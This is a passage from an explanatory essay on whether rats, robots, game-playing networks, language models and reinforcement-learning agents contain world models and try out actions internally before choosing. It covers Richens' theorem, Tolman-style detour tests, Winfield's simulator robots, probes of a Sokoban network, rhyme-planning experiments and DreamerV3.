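For k = 6, the chance of at most six pellets is 0.35, so the best agent presses the right button. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it presses the left. Someone who raises k one step at a time and sees the agent switch at 7 can conclude that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74, without pulling the lever themselves. A test with more pulls would narrow the range.

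An agent with δ = 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, because it only has to do half as well as the best agent. A higher failure rate therefore makes the recovered model less accurate. Repeating the procedure for every action and state recovers the whole model.

Richens and his co-authors also proved that the method fails for an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes. To get a pellet on the next pull, an agent needs to know which of two levers is more likely to deliver one, but not how likely either is to do so. They tested a simplified version of the method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Although these agents failed completely at some goals, the recovered probabilities were accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

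### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not show that the agent uses a model to compare actions, and Richens and his colleagues say that it does not establish how the agent uses the model. An agent could satisfy the theorem by looking up its actions in an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. One could recover the lever's probability from this agent's choices, but the agent would never work out what an action leads to, though whoever filled in the table may have.

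Such a table would be impossibly large for any rich environment, so a real agent with very broad abilities must store its knowledge more compactly, which makes it more likely to contain a usable model. But this argument relies on storage limits and is not part of the proof.

The assumption that the probabilities never change also limits how far the theorem applies to Tolman's criterion. The theorem covers agents that can pursue many different goals in the same surroundings, which corresponds to the first half of the criterion, but it doesn't cover an agent that finds a path blocked. In a separate 2024 result on changed surroundings, Richens and Everitt had concluded that an agent able to adapt to enough changes must have learned a causal model.

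The theorem also does not cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, as a rat in a maze does. Judging by its title, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to such agents.

### Controls for networks

A language model's training data may include descriptions of Tolman's experiments. If someone describes the three-path maze and asks which path the rat should take after meeting the barrier, the model may repeat the textbook answer, path 3. The experimenter should use new names and a new layout, and move the barrier so that path 3 is the wrong answer.

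Momennejad and her colleagues took such precautions, writing new questions based on experiments that had used pictures or videos and checking that GPT-4 could not draw the layouts when given a reference to the original papers. The check is helpful but not conclusive, since a language model may fail to describe a figure even if its training data included similar problems with their solutions.

Keeping test items out of the training data is also not enough. Vafa's team never tested a network on a pair of starting point and destination from its training, but the network had been trained on the same streets. Lampinen's team found that networks could answer some new questions by association. For example, a network trained on text saying that many birds have wings may answer that eagles have wings without inferring it from the fact that eagles are birds. Scores fell when the researchers chose wrong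 answers that were as closely associated with the question as the right one.

A test can also be too easy to pass. Vafa and his co-authors imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that ignored the board and picked columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. For the same reason, a high rate of legal turns in Manhattan is weak evidence of a map.

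The studies also differ in where the agent gets its map and how it learns about the change.

| Test | Source of the map | What changes | How the agent finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolman and Honzik's rats | running the maze | a path closes | it meets the barrier |
| Lampinen and colleagues' mazes | training | the goal | the instruction names it |
| Momennejad and colleagues' rooms | the question | rewards or doors | the question states it |
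| Vafa and colleagues' taxis | training | the taxi's position | the forced turn appears in its directions |

None of these three tests combines a learned map with a closed path that the agent must discover. An experimenter could do this with the taxis by closing a street and marking a failed turn in the list of directions. But a network trained without failed turns could not have learned what the mark means. If the experimenter first trained it with closed streets, it might learn a rule such as avoiding any route near the failure. To check for this, the experimenter would have to train it on closures in one part of the city and test it in another, with some closures that block the next best route and others that do not.

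### Passing and failing under Tolman's criterion

A network that reaches a new goal without practice has stored something about where its actions lead. If it does this for a wide range of goals that take many steps, the theorem implies that one can recover a model from its choices. If it also chooses correctly the first time a street closes in a part of the city where it has never practised with closures, stored values and outdated predictions can't explain the choice. But like the rats, it may have chosen without considering the closed route.

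Failure is harder to interpret, because an agent can have a model, or at least the relevant information, and fail to use it properly. Lampinen's networks failed to use lists they could recite, and the random-walk network failed some detours despite its accurate map. Momennejad and colleagues mention earlier work in which MuZero and Dreamer v2, two agents built around learned world models, failed to adjust when rewards changed. Beckmann and colleagues cite a similar 2026 finding by Lepori and others that language models can form a representation from the text they are given but sometimes fail to use it.

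An experimenter can narrow down the cause of a failed detour by testing the steps separately. When a taxi directed by a language model meets a closed street, the experimenter could ask the model where the taxi is, which streets are open, and which route to take next. If the model answers the first two questions correctly but then sends the taxi back to the closed street, it has the right information but doesn't use it to choose the route. Guthrie found this gap between knowledge and action in Tolman's theory.

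## Artificial agents examined for trials run before acting

A detour test can show that an agent knows which routes are open, but not whether it considered the closed one before it moved. An investigator can also look inside an artificial agent, change what is there, and see whether its behaviour changes. Four kinds of agent are worth examining this way: robots that carry a simulator, a network that plays a puzzle game, language models, and agents that practise in imagination.

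### Robots with a built-in simulator

In *Walterian Creatures* (2007), the roboticist Alan Winfield proposed extending Dennett's ranking with a level for intelligent tools that become independent of their makers. In 2014 Christian Blum, a doctoral student working with Winfield's group in Bristol, built what the group calls a consequence engine. Winfield describes the resulting robot as an artificial Popperian creature in *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014).

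The robot goes through the same four steps about twice a second:

1. A tracking system supplies the positions of the robot and of the other robots around it.
2. For each possible next action, a simulator runs the robot, its neighbours and the walls forward by about ten seconds.
3. The program checks whether any other robot comes too close in the simulation.
4. Dangerous actions lose points, and the robot performs the action with the highest remaining score.

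The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can simulate 300 seconds, or 30 actions of ten seconds each. It runs on a laptop connected to the robot over a wireless network, but Winfield counts it as logically inside the robot.

Before any simulation, each action has a score for how well it serves the robot's task. Suppose driving straight ahead scores 9, bearing left 7 and hanging back 4. If the simulation shows another robot coming too close on the straight path, the program subtracts 100 times the highest score from that action's score. Driving straight ahead then scores 9 − 900 = −891, so the robot bears left, which now has the highest score.

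*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) reports a test in a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide. One robot had to reach the far end while five others wandered, and it counted as in danger whenever another robot was within 22 centimetres. In the control runs, the robot headed straight for the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something. The researchers made 54 runs of each kind with real robots.

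| Average per run | Without the simulator | With the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
| Simulations per update | 0 | 9.1 |

Winfield (2018) says in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* that the simulator reduced the risk to zero, which slightly overstates the result. The comparison also favours the simulator. The control robot's sensors reached only a few centimetres, so it couldn't detect another robot 20 centimetres away, while the robot with the simulator received every nearby robot's position. This better information may explain some of its advantage. A fairer control would receive the same positions and simply turn away from whatever was nearest.

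That doubt is about how much the simulator helps, not whether the robot tries out actions internally. Anyone who reads the program can see that the robot has all four parts of inner trial. It meets Craik's criterion because the simulated robots run the same code as the real ones. It also meets the strong version of Dennett's criterion.

In a further experiment, two robots with simulators approached each other, and each simulator predicted that the other robot would keep moving as it was. In one of five runs, both robots turned into each other's way at the same moment and had to dodge back and forth before they could pass, as people sometimes do on a pavement. This mistake came from a known gap in the model, which left out the other robot's simulator.

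Tolman's criterion is harder to apply. The task scores are separate from the simulator, so giving the robot a new goal would change its next choice without practice. The robot could also steer round a row of parked robots. But the designers wrote the walls into the simulator by hand, so if someone added a wall, the simulated robot would presumably drive through it. As for Sterelny's requirement, Winfield describes robots with the same architecture that predict where another robot is heading and cross its path to keep it out of danger. The same sort of prediction can therefore be used to avoid a robot or to intercept it, though in separately programmed machines.

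The designers also had to decide how far ahead the robot should simulate. If it looked far enough ahead, almost every action would eventually lead to danger, and the robot would be paralysed, much like Guthrie's rat.

### A network that plays Sokoban

Winfield's robots show that engineers can build what Craik and Dennett described. A harder question is whether a network can develop the ability to try out actions internally when nobody has built it in.

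Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled space. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. The network solved more puzzles when it had several extra steps to compute before its first move. They took this as a sign of planning, but a network that had learned complex responses without planning might also benefit from extra computation.

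Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. Each layer of their version of the network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers fitted linear probes to these numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a box will later leave a given square and in which direction. For each possible answer (up, down, left, right or never), the probe computes

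score = sum of (weight × internal number)

and the answer with the highest score wins. Suppose a square has only two internal numbers, 0.9 and 0.2. If the weights for "right" are 2 and 0, and those for "never" are 0 and 2, the scores are 1.8 and 0.4, so the probe predicts that a box will leave to the right.

Together, the predictions for all the squares form arrows that usually run from boxes to targets. Probes that received the board instead of the network's internal numbers did far worse, so the successful probes weren't simply solving the puzzles themselves.

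To test whether the network uses these numbers, Bush and colleagues added the weights for a chosen answer to the internal numbers of a square. In the example, adding the weights for "never" turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.9 and 2.2. The scores become 1.8 for "right" and 4.4 for "never". A network that relies on these numbers should then stop planning to push a box off that square.

They tried this on 200 puzzles where the player could walk a short or a long route, and on 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. In each puzzle, they wrote "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the puzzle by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random weights of similar size instead.

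| Layer changed | Player's route, probe's weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on ordinary difficult puzzles. Their probe predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the plan for a box had the intended effect 49.3 per cent of the time, or 82.5 per cent if success in any one of the three alternative directions counted. Changes that would have left a box stuck tended to fail, and the network usually returned to a better plan when the researchers stopped interfering.

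So the plan controls the moves, but a network could produce a plan as a trained response to the board and carry it out without comparing it with anything.

### What the extra time does

During the extra steps, the plan the probe reads out becomes longer and more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7 per cent. In the puzzles it solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

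The network also gains time to plan by walking in circles. It cannot stand still, but at the start of a puzzle it often walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step slightly reduces its reward. Over the 13,702 circles the researchers recorded, the plan's accuracy score rose by 0.96 points per step, against 0.60 at comparable moments. Giving the network six free steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, these versions replaced much of the circling with standing still.

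This is better evidence than psychologists have for rats that hesitate at a junction, because here the researchers could give the network more time and watch the hesitation disappear. However, the extra time could have helped the network improve a single plan rather than compare several. In 2024 Taufeeque's team concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no number inside the network that represented how good a plan was.

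A year later they had a more detailed account. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network builds its plan:

1. It starts short stretches of path at the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends them square by square. The weights that do this encode where a push in each direction takes a box.
3. Where a path runs into an obstacle, the activity turns negative. The same weights carry the negative activity back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can form.
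4. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

In a puzzle with two equally good paths, both were active at first, but soon only one was. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for the fourth step, both paths stayed active.

This comes close to inner trial. The network represents alternative paths, computes where pushes would lead, and drops paths that fail. But its assessment is crude. It doesn't calculate the length of each path, and it usually takes the shorter one because that one connects box and target first. Its choice still depends on where the paths lead, since a wall across the shorter path would let it choose the longer one.

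The network therefore seems to meet the strong version of Dennett's criterion. It also seems to meet Craik's, because activity spreads from square to square much as a box moves. It shows some of what Tolman's criterion requires, since Bush and colleagues give examples in which walls appear or disappear during a puzzle and the plan changes to fit. But the network receives the whole board as input at every step, so it doesn't have to update a map from memory. Its aim is also always to get boxes onto targets, so these examples don't show whether it could use the same knowledge for a different aim, such as clearing the targets.

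### Do probes find only what the experimenter looks for?

A sceptic can object that a researcher who fits a probe to predict arrows will find them even if the network never uses them, because its internal numbers correlate with many things that play no part in its decisions. The researcher also chooses which of these correlations to look for.

Interventions answer a large part of this objection because they can separate probes that find something the network uses from those that merely predict. In the 2024 study, one probe predicted the player's own moves with an accuracy score of 72 out of 100, and another predicted which box would move next with a score of 74. Changing the activity these probes had identified altered the network's behaviour as intended only 7.1 and 5.5 per cent of the time, respectively.

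Probes can also mislead, so a weak result may come from a poor probe. The 2025 study examined every channel (a set of numbers, one for each square) and found that the earlier probes had mixed channels that carried the plan with others that only correlated with it. Directly changing the channels that carried the plan raised the effect on the player's moves from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent.

A successful intervention also doesn't show what the changed state represents. A visitor can use a family's kitchen clock to predict when the family will have dinner. If the visitor secretly moves the clock forward an hour, the family may eat an hour early. The clock affects when the family eats, but it doesn't contain a plan for dinner.

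Evidence about how the network produces its plan is more helpful. Taufeeque and colleagues identified the weights that extend a path and made them 1.4 times stronger. The network, which had trained only on boards 10 squares wide, then solved a puzzle on a board 40 squares wide. This result is hard to explain if the paths exist only in the experimenters' interpretation.

### A rhyme before the line

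In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku could represent a rhyme word before it began writing the line that ends in it. They found such planned words in only about half of the model's poems, according to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026).

*What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward from backward planning to find out what such a state does. In forward planning, a state at the end of the first line influences the rhyme at the end of the second. In backward planning, the words in between also lead up to that rhyme. The test for backward planning removes the first line and the last word, then has the model complete what remains, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model produces the missing word, "trick", more often than it does after other lines, the words before it were leading up to it.

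*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found forward planning in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the researchers weakened the internal signals for one rhyme and added those for another, the models often ended the line with the new rhyme. The models showed little backward planning. When the researchers removed this intervention and gave the models the words they had written under it, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time.

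*Planning or Improvisation?* found no plan for the rhyme at the line break in smaller open models. Across 8,640 lines, the models chose the rhyme only when they reached it. Attempts to influence the very next word almost always worked, but the influence had disappeared six words later. The method depended on recognisable features and might have missed a plan in some other form, but a test that did not use features also found nothing at the line break. These results don't refute Anthropic's, because its model is hundreds or thousands of times larger and planning may strengthen with size.

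Even in the larger model, a rhyme word that is active in advance is more like a goal than a trial. Suppose the first line ends in "night". A model that represents "light" and writes towards it has selected an ending. To try out "light" internally, it would also have to predict what sort of line that ending would allow, and drop the word if the line would be bad. The rhyme experiments show an internal state that influences a later word, which is part of what Guthrie asked for, but they don't show a prediction of consequences. They therefore give no reason to say that the models meet Craik's criterion or the strong version of Dennett's.

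### Agents that write down what would happen

Other systems based on language models do predict consequences, in writing. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) describe several in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*. One, from 2023, advises people on what to say. It proposes several remarks, simulates how the audience would react to each, and recommends the best. Another, published by Taylor Webb and colleagues in 2025, divides planning among several language models. One proposes actions, another predicts the resulting state, and another evaluates that state. The planner also searches through a tree of possible actions, and does well on problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

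Such an agent appears to have all four parts of inner trial. The Tower of Hanoi planner also follows Craik's three steps, since it turns the discs into symbols, derives new symbols, and turns these back into a move. But it is unclear whether the written prediction determines the agent's choice.

Whether an agent's choice depends on its predictions is partly a matter of design. An evaluating model that receives only the predicted state must base its evaluation on the prediction, but one that also receives the proposed action could evaluate the action directly and ignore the prediction. A single language model that writes out predictions and then chooses can ignore them even more easily, because it may already be more likely to choose one action before it writes any predictions.

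The rhyme experiments show that this can happen in principle. When the Qwen-3 models returned to the original rhyme, the final word did not follow from the intermediate words they had written. With the influence in place, they were equally likely to produce the new rhyme whether those words came from the original line or the altered one. The internal state no longer matched the written words, and it had more effect on the rhyme than they did. A written prediction might likewise have less effect on a choice than what the model had already computed about the action.

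People judged the remarks recommended by the 2023 system better than those from versions with parts missing. This suggests the parts are useful, but a part may help only because it makes the system produce more text before it decides.

An experimenter could test whether an agent's predictions affect its choices by swapping them. Suppose an agent is deciding how to tell a friend about a mistake, and writes that the friend will resent a blunt remark but welcome a gentle one. Just before it chooses, the experimenter swaps the two predictions. If the agent chooses the gentle remark in 90 of 100 cases without the swap but only 10 with it, the predictions determine the choice. If it still chooses the gentle remark in 85, they make little difference. The experimenter should use cases where either reaction is plausible, because an agent that rejects an absurd prediction may be relying on a better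 one that it has not written down.

An agent that passes this test meets the strong version of Dennett's criterion. Whether it also meets Craik's depends on what it predicts. A correct list of where the discs will be shares the structure of the puzzle, but a sentence saying that a friend will be hurt need not come from anything that works like the friend. The written format makes it easy to change the goal, since one can just tell the agent the new one, but the agent still has to use its predictions to pursue it.

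### Practising in imagination

Bush and colleagues point out that reinforcement-learning researchers use the word "planning" both for using a model of the environment during training and for using one when choosing an action. MuZero does the latter. Before each move, it searches through possible sequences of actions in its model and picks an action that seems to lead to the best long-run result.

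DreamerV3 tries out actions in an inner model during training. It learns a world model from experience, uses it to generate imagined sequences of actions and results, and trains a policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation) on them. When DreamerV3 acts, the policy supplies the action immediately. The agent still uses part of its world model to keep track of its surroundings, but it doesn't run the model forward to predict the results of possible actions.

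Suppose such an agent starts with a 50 per cent chance of stepping forward at the edge of a pit. After it imagines falling in thousands of times, the chance drops to 0.1 per cent. When it comes to a real pit, it steps back without predicting anything about that pit. It is better off than a Skinnerian creature, which would have to fall into a real pit to learn. But it steps back out of habit, like a pilot who has crashed many times in a simulator and now recovers from a stall automatically.

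DreamerV3's training can include all four parts of inner trial, but at the edge of the pit the agent does not predict what its action will do. An investigator could show the difference by editing the world model so that it predicts a soft landing. An agent that tries out each action in the model before performing it might now jump, while DreamerV3 would continue to step back until further imagined practice had changed its policy.

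Whether a simulation counts as a trial depends more on what it simulated than on when it ran. A rat's replay of a route can count even if it happens well before the rat chooses. DreamerV3 instead uses imagined sequences to train a general policy, and those sequences may not have included the situation it now faces.

A behavioural test may not show whether an agent tries out actions in its model just before acting or did so earlier, during training. If an agent learns in the evening that a path is closed and practises in imagination overnight, it may take the right detour in the morning. To tell, the experimenter would have to test it immediately or stop it from practising in the meantime. An agent that passes only after a night of practice meets Craik's criterion during training but not when it acts, and it fails Tolman's requirement that its next choice be correct.

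MuZero searches before it acts, but it is a hard case for Craik in another way, because its designers trained its model to predict only rewards, values and likely moves. One could say either that the model works like the game in the respects that matter for choosing a move, or that it only produces the right scores. Such a model also has the goal it was trained on built into it. That may be why, in the earlier work that Momennejad and her colleagues mention, MuZero failed to adjust when the rewards changed, even though it tries out actions before every move.
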